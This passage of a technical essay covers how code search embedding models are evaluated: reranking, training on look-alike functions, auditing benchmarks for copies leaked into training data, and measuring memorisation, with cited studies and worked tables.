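The later step also has to work. It is often a reranker, a model that reads the query and a candidate together and scores the pair. Kapoor did not test any rerankers, but Xue and colleagues did in CoREB, whose pool contains both correct and failed solutions to each problem. When both kinds reached the first ten results, a failed solution ranked above every correct one for more than 55% of queries, whichever embedding model they used. That isn't necessarily worse than chance, since with one correct and two failed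 solutions, random order would put a failed one first 67% of the time.

Xue and colleagues then applied four existing rerankers to the results of one of the best models. All four lowered nDCG@10 for text-to-code search, by between 0.1% and 8.3%. A reranker they trained on similar data, including failed solutions, raised it, but the overall score doesn't show whether the gain came from rejecting failed solutions or from recognising the right problem.

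Evidence from mathematics suggests that general language models can do part of this job. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) searched 117,088 competition problems for reworded versions of a given problem. The pool also contained near-copies with different mathematics, such as one with a reversed inequality. With light rewording, a Gemini embedding model ranked the right problem in the top ten 97.6% of the time, but first only 12.2% of the time. Having Claude Haiku 4.5 choose among the ten closed 58% of that gap, raising the first-place rate to about 62%. With heavy rewording, it closed only 5% of the corresponding gap. Across three language models and all short-prompt conditions, the share of the gap closed ranged from 5% to 63%.

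Where tests exist, running the candidates against them is more reliable than any reranker. But if a reranker or a test suite selects the correct function, that isn't evidence that the embedding model recognised what the function does.

### Training on look-alikes

Ordinary training pairs rarely require a model to notice a small error, so one remedy is to add pairs that do. *Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts* (2021) describes training on two automatic rewrites of each program, an equivalent one that the model should place near the original and one with an injected bug that it should place far from it.

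Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, used language models to write four kinds of variants of existing programs, one for each combination of similar or different text and same or different function. They checked the variants by running them. The kind that matters here has similar text but a different function. These variants differ more from the original than Kapoor's near-clones do.

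In the test, two programs were classified as doing the same thing if their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. Before training, the embedding model BGE-M3 classified almost every pair this way and scored 0.003 out of 1 on look-alikes. Training on ordinary solutions to the same set of tasks raised this score to 0.149, and training on the new variants raised it to 0.743. The model still recognised programs that did the same thing.

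That is a large improvement, but two things limit what we can conclude from it. First, the roughly 2,400 look-alikes all come from 104 programming tasks, so the test measures generalisation only if all variants of a task are on the same side of the train-test split. Second, passing a threshold doesn't show that a model ranks results well. When Li and colleagues tested a stronger model, bge-en-icl, on searching for code with code, training on that search task raised accuracy from 32.5% to 42.3%, and adding the variants raised it only to 43.4%. However, the search pool had no deliberate look-alikes, so the model had little opportunity to use what it might have learned about them.

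Geng and colleagues directly measured how often models rank the better of two snippets higher. They trained two RepLLaMA models on pairs of good and bad code. The contest submissions in these pairs came from problems outside their benchmark. After training, the models ranked the better snippet higher more often, with gains of up to 20% to 30%, and their ordinary search scores barely changed. So training can teach a model to rank correct code higher on new problems. But the training and test submissions came from the same source, so the models might have learned what rejected submissions typically look like. Testing the retrained models on ExecRetrieval would show whether the improvement extends to other kinds of errors.

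A preference for tidy or typical code can raise all these scores, because the correct snippet always looks better. NevIR, a text benchmark about negation, avoids this by giving each pair of nearly identical documents two queries, one for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the pair correctly for both queries, so guessing scores 25% and always preferring the same document scores 0%. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) reports that after training on such pairs, models that encode the query and document separately reached about 50%, and models that read them together reached about 75%.

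The same design would work for code. Snippets A and B, with their opposite queries, already form such a pair, but their code is very different. A closer pair would be two functions that are identical except that one uses `<` and the other uses `>`, with one query for the values below a limit and another for the values above it. To rank the two functions correctly for both queries, a model would have to connect the direction of the comparison with the wording of the query.

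## Checking a benchmark for copies and leaked data

Renaming code or adding near-clones can show which features a ranking depends on, but not whether the test pairs were in the training data. An overlap audit checks this by comparing the benchmark with the training data. A match means the model could have memorised the answer, but finding out whether the match raised the score requires a separate measurement.

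### How test items end up in training data

Programmers copy code between projects, so a function that a benchmark takes from one repository may also appear in a dozen others. A random split makes this worse by dividing repositories, which can put one version of a file in the training set and another in the test set. Benchmarks also leak after release, because their authors publish them on GitHub, other people copy them into their own repositories, and companies download those repositories to train language models. Even if nobody copies the benchmark, a test set built from GitHub docstrings can overlap with training pairs also built from them, because both come from the same files.

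Concern about this in machine learning for code goes back largely to Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, who measured near-duplicates in ten datasets. Their creators had all tried to remove exact copies. These are five of the results:

| Dataset | Surplus copies (%) | Test items with a copy in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concode (Java methods) | 68.7 | 77.8 |
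| Python docstrings v2 (functions) | 31.5 | 37.4 |
| JavaScript-150k (files) | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Java-Large (files) | 20.2 | 24.1 |
| Java-Small (files) | 4.7 | 5.7 |

The last column assumes a random split with 60% of the data in training. If a test item belongs to a group of *c* near-identical items and a share *p* of the data goes into training, the chance that at least one of its copies lands there is

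$$1-(1-p)^{c-1}$$

If a random split puts 60% of the data in the training set (*p* = 0.6), a test item with one copy elsewhere in the dataset has a 60% chance of having that copy in the training set. For an item with four copies, the chance that at least one is there is 97%. A larger training share raises the risk, and under COSEA's random split the chance for a snippet with one copy was 75%.

In one of Allamanis's experiments, a code-completion model predicted 17.7% of identifiers correctly when the training data could include copies of test files, and 8.6% when it could not.

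Copies within the test set can instead lower a search score, since only the labelled copy counts as correct.

### Running the audit

Checking for copies starts with removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, extra spaces and alternative Unicode forms of the same character. Comments should also be removed from code, but the docstring needs its own comparison because it is the query in many benchmarks. An exact search then finds identical queries, code and query-code pairs. This search is fast and its matches are rarely wrong, but it misses a copy if even one variable has been renamed.

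Near copies need a measure of overlap. Allamanis collected the identifiers and literal values in each file and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in either:

$$J(S,T)=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}$$

He counted two files as duplicates if this was above 0.8 and a version that also counts repeats was above 0.7. Snippet A, the function that converts seconds to a time, has ten distinct tokens if the format string counts as one. This is how it compares with four other functions:

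| Compared with snippet A | Shared | Distinct in either | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with the function renamed `format_duration` | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |
| A copy with 60 changed to 100 | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |
| Snippet B, the inverse function | 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| Snippet C, A with all its names replaced | 3 | 17 | 0.18 |

The two light edits pass the threshold, and also the one for repeats, at 0.86. Snippet C copies all of A's logic but scores lower than the function that does the opposite. Allamanis also left out files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens, a limit that would exclude snippet A and many functions in search benchmarks. Auditing short functions requires lowering that limit and accepting more false alarms.

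Another common method flags two texts if they share any sequence of 13 consecutive words. A text of *n* words contains *n* − 12 such sequences. A 60-word docstring has 48, and changing one word breaks at most 13 of them, so the method still finds the copy. A 25-word docstring has only 13, and all of them include the middle word, so changing that word hides the copy. Snippet A has 14 words when split at the spaces, so it has two sequences. Both include the function's name, so this method misses the copy called `format_duration`, which comparing token sets does find.

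Someone should then read the matches, or at least a sample. Allamanis inspected 200 pairs of files and found no false positives, but later audits found many with looser settings and shorter texts.

After finding the copies, researchers can split the benchmark again. A repository's code, its forks and any near copies elsewhere should all go on the same side of the split. Splitting by project alone helps but isn't enough. In Java-Large, it reduced the share of test files with a copy in the training data from 24.1% to 8.9%. Training on older code and testing on newer code is closer to how people use a search tool, but this split still needs a check for copies because a programmer can paste an old function into a new file.

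### Query, code or pair

In code search, a match can involve the query, the code or both. For each test pair, the audit should list the training examples with a matching query and the training examples with matching code. Comparing the two lists gives four kinds of overlap:

| Overlap | What training contained, if the test pair is "convert seconds to time" and snippet A |
|---|---|
| Query seen | The same words with a different function |
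| Code seen | Snippet A with a different description, or none |
| Both seen apart | The query with one function, and snippet A with another description |
| Pair seen | The query and snippet A in the same example |

The model learns the exact association being tested only if its training data contains the query paired with the correct function. If training paired the query with a function that does something else, having seen the query can make the model do worse. An audit that reports a single contamination rate doesn't separate these cases.

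Leaked code and leaked query-code pairs are harder to distinguish in a language model's pretraining data, which consists of whole files. A copied file normally keeps its docstrings, so if a benchmark uses docstrings as queries, pretraining data that contains the benchmark's code usually contains the matching queries too.

### An audit of a Russian code search benchmark

In *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise*, Chesnokov and Mingazov (2026) published an audit that separates most of these cases. 1C:Enterprise is a business software platform whose programming language has Russian keywords. Their benchmark has 2,883 forum questions and 530 short titles from the FastCode snippet catalogue, each with one correct piece of code. They trained a search model on 784,057 examples made from public GitHub code, with queries written by a language model.

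They normalised the text, searched for exact matches, and then looked for shared 13-word sequences. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Match with the training data | Forum | FastCode |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 1 | 35 |
| Code only | 180 | 75 |
| Query and code | 0 | 11 |
| Neither | 2,702 | 409 |

On this count, 22.8% of FastCode is contaminated. However, all 46 matching queries are generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array" and "Path to a file", which two people can easily write independently. The 13-word test didn't rule out such coincidences because it compares the whole text when a text is shorter than 13 words, so it flagged the same 46 queries as the exact search. Chesnokov and Mingazov attribute the overlap in FastCode largely to these short titles and to boilerplate code. When they removed all 302 flagged items from the two sets, their model's average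 score rose only slightly, from 0.5992 to 0.6011.

No test pair had an exact copy in training. But for the 11 items where both query and code matched, a training example could still contain the same title with a lightly edited version of the code. Checking whether both matches came from the same example would show whether this happened.

I would worry more about the 180 forum items in which only the code matched.

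A language model wrote the training queries after reading the code, so if it read a copy of a forum answer, it may have paraphrased the forum question. The audit would then record only "code seen", even though the search model had in effect seen both the question and its answer. Chesnokov and Mingazov acknowledge that matching word sequences misses paraphrases. Their audit also covers only their own training set, not the data used to train the Russian text-embedding model they started from.

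### Benchmarks in a pretraining corpus

Few developers publish their pretraining data, but the developers of StarCoder, a language model for code, did. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) compared the Python, Java and C/C++ files in that data with 83 software engineering benchmarks. There were 1.7 trillion possible pairs, so they used MinHash, which reduces each text to a short signature used to estimate Jaccard similarity. They then compared in full only the texts whose signatures partly agreed. The program flagged about 6,700 pairs, and people read them all and confirmed 1,950 as copies. For one Java code-review benchmark, all 1,330 flagged pairs were false alarms.

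The average leakage was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. These averages give every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. QuixBugs, which has only 40 items and leaked completely, accounts for more than half of the Python figure. Counting items instead, 606 of about 46,000 Python items leaked, or 1.3%. (The paper prints 10.8% for APPS, a set of programming problems, but 108 leaked problems out of 10,000 is 1.1%.)

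Most of these benchmarks were nearly clean, but a few were badly compromised. QuixBugs leaked because StarCoder's data included a copy of its repository. BigCloneBench, a Java benchmark for detecting copied code, had a leakage rate of 55.7%, mostly because of a single project that was probably in both its source data and StarCoder's. Other leaks came from GitHub issues and from solutions to problems on LeetCode, a site for programming exercises.

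Code search benchmarks reuse some of the 83 benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP, although none of the 83 was designed for code search. Only 1.8% of HumanEval and 0.4% of MBPP appeared in StarCoder's data. These low figures are weak evidence about other models, because StarCoder's developers had removed both benchmarks from it.

### Base models that recite the test

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues found much higher rates without access to training data. They tested four public base models, which are language models with general training but no tuning to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order and with the reference answers.

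An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and the full reference answer, apart from capitals and spacing. These are the rates (%) for three code benchmarks:

| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

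This is strong evidence that HumanEval leaked into training data. Two of the models reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from one of its problems. Programming skill alone would not explain the misspelling, or why the problems appeared in the benchmark's order.

A low rate is much weaker evidence that a model has not seen the test. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems, yet ERNIE's rate on it was only 6.1%, probably because the reference solutions differ and the rule requires an exact match. Qin and colleagues warn that zero matches don't prove the training data excluded the test. The method can also raise false alarms. It flagged 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, a language test built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word, as leaked in all four models, because a model that sees one sentence can often guess the other.

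### From base models to embedding models

Many embedding models are language models that have been trained further for search. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, which led a major retrieval leaderboard in July 2026, started from Ministral-3-8B-Instruct. If the starting model has memorised HumanEval's problems and their solutions, an embedding model made from it could already link each problem to its solution before search training begins. The developer could then truthfully report that the search training contained no test data.

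This is an inference, because Qin and colleagues tested no embedding models, and a model that can recite a solution after its problem may not give the two similar embeddings. Search training might strengthen the link between problem and solution, weaken it or leave it unused.

Turning a language model into an embedding model might also make a leak harder to find, because an embedding model outputs vectors and can't be asked to continue a test set. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a related problem in language models that write out their reasoning. A classifier could at first detect contamination from the models' internal vectors, but not after further training by reinforcement learning. The continuation test is therefore better run on the original language model, if its weights are public.

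### Fresh data

The simplest way to avoid old leaks is to test on code written after the model's training data ends. The cutoff is the latest date across all training stages, including those of the underlying language model. New code can still repeat old code, because people keep writing common functions, such as one that converts seconds to a time, and coding assistants reproduce solutions from their training data. A new benchmark also goes out of date quickly, because the next generation of models can train on it.

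CoREB rewrites old problems, which protects against exact recall of their wording. A model may still link the underlying task to a solution it has seen.

### Private test sets

A benchmark's owners can instead keep the test secret. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) describes a retrieval leaderboard with both public datasets, including HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, and private ones that only the maintainers can use. A model that does much worse on the private sets has probably overfitted the public ones, according to the announcement.

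The published scores are harder to read than that. These are averages over all of RTEB's subjects, which include law, finance and healthcare as well as code, as listed by the developer Octen (nDCG@10, out of 100):

| Model | Public | Private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 79.53 | 81.57 | +2.04 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.10 | 78.38 | +5.28 |
| voyage-3-large | 74.34 | 82.77 | +8.43 |
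| gemini-embedding-001 | 72.18 | 80.75 | +8.57 |

All four models score higher on the private sets, so those sets must be easier for them, and even a contaminated model might not score lower on them. Only the differences between models are therefore informative. Octen's model leads Voyage's by about five points on the public sets but trails it by about one on the private sets. Octen's model may have trained on the public sets or on very similar data, or it may be weaker on the languages and topics of the private sets.

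A cleaner design is to collect one set of items, split it at random, and publish only one part. The two parts then differ in difficulty only by chance, so a model that does better on the public part has probably benefited from exposure to it. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, compares a public and a private part in this way. Across 47 model configurations, scores on the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model's public score stood out as inflated.

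A private benchmark can also contain public code. One of RTEB's private code sets consists of docstrings and functions from GitHub, with the function signatures removed. Which functions were chosen is secret, but they may well be in the models' training data. And to test a commercial model through its API, the maintainers have to send the private texts to the company that runs it.

The comparison is currently unavailable because the maintainers have temporarily removed the column of private scores, according to the leaderboard page, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual*. MTEB's code now ranks models on the public tasks alone. A team with its own code can still build a private test from its own queries. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025) reports that Tom Aarsen, one of RTEB's authors, recommends this to anyone who has the data. Code that has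 never left the company is the best material, as long as no supplier has trained on it.

### Disclosure and closed training data

Outsiders can run the whole audit only if the training data is published. Most disclosures are much less complete. MTEB, the project that hosts RTEB, labels models by how much of a benchmark their developers say they trained on. According to Hugging Face, these reports typically cover only the benchmark's training split. A developer can also report honestly without knowing that a web crawl in the training data contains a copy of the test set. KennethEnevoldsen (2025) suggested showing models with unknown training data with a warning sign, out of concern that users would turn off a filter that hid the well-known commercial models.

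When a model's training data is closed, Zhou and colleagues recommend auditing the largest open corpus available instead. A match there makes a leak likely, since companies collect much the same public code, but finding no match is only weak evidence that nothing leaked. They also tested whether a model's confidence could reveal leaks, using a set in which half the items had leaked. Of the items StarCoder predicted with the most confidence, usually only 40% to 50% had leaked, so picking items at random would have worked at least as well.

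Paraphrased copies are hard to detect even when the training data is fully open. Running the code could catch a renamed copy such as snippet C, but it would also flag every independently written function that does the same job. For a task as common as converting seconds to a time, almost any new query rewords something in the training data. No similarity threshold can then separate a reworded copy from a new request for the same thing.

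## Measuring how much a score depends on memorised examples

An overlap audit can find copies of test items in the training data, but a copy only matters if it raised the score. StarCoder solved the APPS problems known to have leaked into its training data 4.9 times as often as other APPS problems. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, cite this as evidence that leaks inflate scores. But people copy popular problems most often, and those may also be easier. Measuring the effect of the copies requires estimating how StarCoder would have done on the same problems without them.

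### Corrupting the training labels

One way to measure how much a model can memorise is to train it on wrong labels, since no general rule predicts them. Rabin, Alipour and colleagues (2021) did this for several code tasks, including search, in *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on 97,580 pairs of Ruby functions and descriptions from CodeSearchNet. Half the pairs matched, and the model had to classify each pair as matching or not. They then flipped a share of the labels and trained a new copy for up to 50 passes through the data.

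With only two labels, a model can also learn the true rule in reverse. The amount it has to memorise is therefore greatest when half the labels are flipped:

| Labels flipped | Training labels the best simple rule gets right | Pairs left to memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 25% | 75% | 24,395 |
| 50% | 50% | 48,790 |
| 75% | 75% (in reverse) | 24,395 |
| 100% | 100% (in reverse) | 0 |

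Training accuracy converged towards the same point at every noise level, so CodeBERT must have memorised tens of thousands of arbitrary labels. As expected from the table, training with all labels flipped looked the same as training with none flipped, and training with 75% flipped looked like training with 25% flipped. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation pairs fell as the noise increased.

The training accuracy alone did not show which models were memorising. The validation scores revealed it, but only because Rabin and colleagues had clean labels and an uncorrupted model to compare with. Even at low noise, the model's confidence in its predictions changed, and so did how unevenly the loss was spread over the training pairs. Using either measurement also requires a comparison with a deliberately corrupted copy of the data.

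In a second experiment, Rabin and colleagues put the correct label in the input by replacing frequent words in training pairs with "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE". Training accuracy was high. But when every training pair contained such a marker, the model classified all the ordinary validation pairs as matches and was right 50% of the time. The model had learned a shortcut rather than memorised the pairs, but training accuracy didn't show this either.

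Label corruption requires the training data and code, and one training run per noise level. It measures what a model can memorise, which may be much more than it does memorise when the labels are correct. Rabin and colleagues concede that using these results to infer how much the model memorised from the original data would be circular. Their CodeBERT model also took the query and code together as one input. For an embedding model, the equivalent test would be to shuffle the descriptions of some training functions and measure how often the trained model ranked each of those functions first for its new description.

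### Training with and without an example

The exact test of a memorised association is to train the model again without the pair. *Counterfactual memorisation* is the difference this makes, averaged over many training runs. The definition comes from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) and works for any score:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb E_{S\ni x}\big[s(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb E_{S'\not\ni x}\big[s(A(S'),x)\big]$$

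Here *A*(*S*) is the model trained on dataset *S*, and *s* is its score on the example *x*. The first average covers training sets that include *x*, and the second covers those that don't.

In this invented case, the score is the reciprocal rank, and there are four models with each pair and four without it:

| Training pair | Pair included | Pair excluded | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "convert seconds to time", snippet A | 1, 1, 1, 1/2 (mean 0.88) | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 (mean 0.50) | 0.38 |
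| "sort a list", a function that sorts a list | 1, 1, 1, 1 (mean 1.00) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (mean 1.00) | 0 |
| "resize an image", a function that reads a tax table | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 (mean 0.63) | 1/40, 1/50, 1/50, 1/100 (mean 0.02) | 0.61 |

The second pair has the highest score. It shows no memorisation because the models can rank it correctly from other examples. The third pair is a labelling mistake, so a model can only rank it highly by memorising it. Snippet A would keep more than half its score without the pair.

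These numbers would be misleading if the training data also contained a renamed copy of snippet A with the same docstring. Removing only the original would barely lower the score, so memorisation would appear to be near zero. The experimenter therefore has to remove all the copies together.

When a test pair in the benchmark is a near copy of a training pair, the relevant quantity is how much the training pair changes the test pair's score. Feldman and Zhang (2020) call this influence in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. It uses the same subtraction, but *s* is the score on the test pair.

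The main obstacle is the number of training runs. Measuring every example in a dataset of 50,000 this way, with a standard error below 0.1, would take millions. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so that each example was missing from about 30% of the models and the same models could be used to measure every example. They still trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on each of two smaller datasets. They also tried retraining only the last layer, which takes much less computation, but this completely failed to detect memorised examples. Retraining a small layer on top of a frozen embedding model would probably fail too, because most of the memorisation seems to happen in the layers below.

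Group averages need far fewer runs. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, compared two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and has the same two-encoder design as most code search models. Both versions trained on a shared set of pairs, and each also trained on pairs that the other never saw. For code search, their score for a query **q** and snippet **c** would be

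$$a=\cos(\mathbf q,\mathbf c)-\overline{\cos(\mathbf q,\mathbf c')}-\overline{\cos(\mathbf q',\mathbf c)}$$

where **c**′ and **q**′ are unrelated snippets and queries, and the bars mean averages. Subtracting these averages matters because a model can give high cosines to everything. Memorisation is the value of *a* in the model that saw the pair minus its value in the other. It averaged 0.440 for correctly captioned images and 0.586 for images with wrong captions.

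Code search models may memorise wrong descriptions in the same way, and they have plenty to memorise, because many docstrings fit their code poorly.

### When memorising helps

Memorising a pair can also help with new queries. Suppose only one function in the training data converts Julian day numbers, which astronomers use to count days, to calendar dates. The model has no other example of such code to learn from, so it has to memorise this one. If a user later asks for the same conversion in different words, the memorised pair can help the model find another function that does it.

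Feldman made a general argument of this kind in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Many datasets have a long tail, in which rare cases together make up a large part of the data. When a strange example appears only once in the training data, a model can't distinguish a rare case from a mistake, so to do well on rare cases it must memorise some mistakes too.

In the ImageNet experiments, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. For each of 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the test set, a single memorised training image made a large difference to accuracy on that test image.

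In CLIP, however, removing the most memorised pairs improved performance on new data. Many of those pairs had wrong captions, which may explain the difference. A high memorisation score therefore doesn't show whether a pair helps or harms a search model on new queries.

### Adding test data on purpose

In an injection experiment, researchers add test items to the training data and measure how much the test score rises. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for code translation, code generation and code summarisation in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*. They compared four kinds of leak: only the input, only the output, both separately, and both as a pair.

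They pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch with and without the leaked items. They then fine-tuned each model on up to 100,000 examples of its task, for 50 passes. After this, none of the four kinds of leak had significantly raised the scores. But when they tested GPT-2 before fine-tuning, paired leaks made a large difference:

| Task and measure | Before fine-tuning: clean | Before: leaked | After fine-tuning: clean | After: leaked |
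|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# (CodeBLEU) | 10.00 | 41.48 | 33.97 | 34.04 |
| Description to Java (CodeBLEU) | 5.77 | 14.55 | 7.47 | 7.52 |
| Java to description (ROUGE-L) | 4.30 | 7.19 | 5.50 | 5.76 |

Both measures score the overlap between the output and a reference answer, out of 100. In all three tasks, the leaked model scored lower after fine-tuning than before, so fine-tuning seems to have overwritten much of what the model had memorised. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on only 500 examples, the effect of the leak was still clear in most cases after five passes.

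LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and StarCoder (15.5 billion) were too large to retrain, so the researchers took 100 items per task from the models' training data and made copies with parts of the names changed, such as `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`. When the description and code had appeared together in training, the models scored 5.62% to 21.82% higher on the originals than on the copies in code generation, and 6.50% to 18.43% higher in summarisation. These percentages are relative, so the largest is the difference between scores of 4.72 and 5.75 out of 100.

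The anonymisation tests showed that renaming can lower a score even without a leak. But when only the code had leaked, the models did no better at generating the original code than the renamed code. This suggests that renaming itself did little to lower the scores here, which makes memorisation the likelier explanation for the paired results.

The finding that the other leaks had no effect is less certain. The paper describes its significance tests as two-sided, so they should detect lower scores on leaked items as well as higher ones. But in one comparison, LLaMA scored 24.80 on leaked items and 26.54 on altered ones, with almost no variation between runs, and the reported p-value is 1.000. Only a one-sided test for higher scores on leaked items would give that value. The tests also compare five repeated runs on the same items, so they don't show whether the result would hold for other items.

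None of the three tasks was search, where leaks could have a larger or smaller effect. A model that generates code must reproduce the answer token by token, but a search model only has to give it a slightly higher cosine similarity than the next snippet, so even weak memorisation might change a ranking. But many embedding models are trained at length on search after pretraining, which might overwrite what they memorised from an earlier leak, as fine-tuning did in GPT-2. If the leak were in the search training itself, no later stage would overwrite the memorised examples.

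*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes language models pretrained with 0 to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more.

An efficient design for a code search model would split the test pairs at random into two halves and train two models on the same training data, adding a different half for each. Each test pair would then be in one model's training data but not the other's. Repeating this with 1, 10 and 100 copies of each added pair would show how the effect grows. This design needs the full training set-up and at least two training runs for each number of copies. Yang and colleagues used 3,500 GPU-hours for their small models, but only 100 to test the large ones without retraining.

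### Comparing familiar and new queries

People who can't retrain a model can still group its test queries by how similar they are to the training data and score each group separately. This requires the training data or a good substitute for it, but takes little more work than an ordinary evaluation.

A single average can hide large differences between the groups. In this invented example, 80% of the benchmark's queries resemble training queries, but only 20% of a company's own queries do:

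| | MRR, familiar queries | MRR, new queries | Benchmark average | Company average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Model Q | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Model P wins on the benchmark, but Model Q would serve the company much better.

The 80% figure is realistic for some tests. In *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models*, Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2022) had people compare the queries in a well-known text search test with its training queries. They found a training query with the same intent for 51% of the test queries, and one with a similar intent for another 28%. In a later edition of the test, the query "do google docs auto save" corresponded to the training query "do google docs automatically save".

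Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar queries can mislead, because familiar queries may also be easier. *HRM-Text* (2026) groups test items by how many of their tokens belong to sequences that also occur in the training data, then checks whether scores differ significantly between the groups. On one reading test, its larger model's scores differed significantly when the sequences were 13 tokens long but not when they were 20. Neither result could separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty.

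Zhan and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the test queries fixed and changing the training data. They trained one copy of each model on the training queries closest to the test queries, and another on the same number of queries with the closest ones excluded. These are the nDCG@10 scores with 14,000 training queries:

| Model | Similar training queries | Dissimilar training queries | Change |
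|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.485 | 0.490 | +1% |
| Embedding model | 0.617 | 0.529 | −14% |
| ColBERT | 0.597 | 0.585 | −2% |
| Reranker | 0.679 | 0.645 | −5% |

ColBERT keeps a separate vector for each token and compares these vectors when a query arrives. The embedding model beat ColBERT when trained on similar queries but lost when trained on dissimilar ones. The scores with dissimilar training queries also better predicted how models would do in a new field. Across 24 embedding models, their rank correlation with scores on a medical search test was 0.841, compared with 0.537 for the scores with similar queries.

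The 14% drop may not all come from memorisation. A model trained on queries about Google Docs also learns the subject's vocabulary, which helps it with new questions about Google Docs. For code search, it would help to split the test pairs into three groups: those with a near copy in training, those on a familiar topic but without a near copy, and those on a new topic. A lower score on the second group than on the first would be the better evidence of memorisation.

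A small drop in score after similar training examples are removed doesn't rule out earlier exposure. One of Zhan and colleagues' embedding models had been pretrained on the passages it later searched, and its Recall@100 did not fall when similar training queries were removed. A split based only on the last stage of training doesn't account for what the model learned earlier. This problem is common because many embedding models are first pretrained on web data so large that, according to *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), nobody can fully rule out contamination.

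### Testing on a new programming language

Testing on a different language or type of code moves further from the training data. *GenCodeSearchNet* fine-tunes models on Python functions only, then tests them on five other languages from CodeSearchNet, on AdvTest, on CoSQA and on StatCodeSearch, a new set of 1,070 comments and code fragments in R. The R code comes from psychology and social science projects on the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research materials, not GitHub. The benchmark measures whether a model can tell matching from mismatched pairs of text and code, and where it ranks the right snippet among 99 random distractors. The paper also gives ranking results for CodeT5+ and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 without this fine-tuning.

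| Model | Matching accuracy, R | MRR, R | MRR, AdvTest | MRR, CoSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.961 | 0.025 | 0.419 | 0.109 |
| CodeT5+, fine-tuned | 0.906 | 0.058 | 0.277 | 0.048 |
| CodeT5+, not fine-tuned | – | 0.631 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | – | 0.795 | 0.826 | 0.944 |

The paper attributes the very low scores in the first two rows to overfitting during fine-tuning. But CodeBERT's two results on R are inconsistent. Random guessing among 100 snippets gives an MRR of 0.052, twice what CodeBERT scored. A model with 96.1% matching accuracy would wrongly accept at most about eight of the 99 distractors on average, so even if they all outranked the right answer, its MRR should be at least 0.11. Either the ranking step contains an error, or the mismatched pairs in the matching test were easier to recognise than the distractors. Until someone resolves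 this, these two rows are poor evidence of memorisation.

The other two rows are more informative. Both models did worse on R than on any other test set in the paper's main results. The paper suggests this may be because the other sets come from GitHub and may have been in the models' training data. But R is also a less common language, and its snippets are fragments of analysis scripts instead of whole functions. A keyword baseline such as BM25 would help show how much harder the R queries are. An MRR of 0.795 on code that probably wasn't in the training data is still hard to explain by memorised pairs alone, though matching words could account for much of it.

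### Inferring what was in the training data

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can use membership inference, which estimates from the model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular item. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a second model, the shadow model, on half of a benchmark. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the shadow model's answers on that half from its answers on the other half, and applied the classifier to the model under investigation. The method needs the model's probabilities for each token as well as its answers.

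The classifier detected over 65% of the 108 APPS problems known to have leaked into StarCoder's training data. That figure is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate, since a classifier that flagged every problem would detect all 108. Fine-tuning on a benchmark also leaves a more recent trace in a model than a few copies in a huge pretraining set do.

A dataset that only resembles a model's training data can also appear to have been part of it. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports scores near 100% for datasets that a model had trained on, and up to 60% for related datasets it had never seen.

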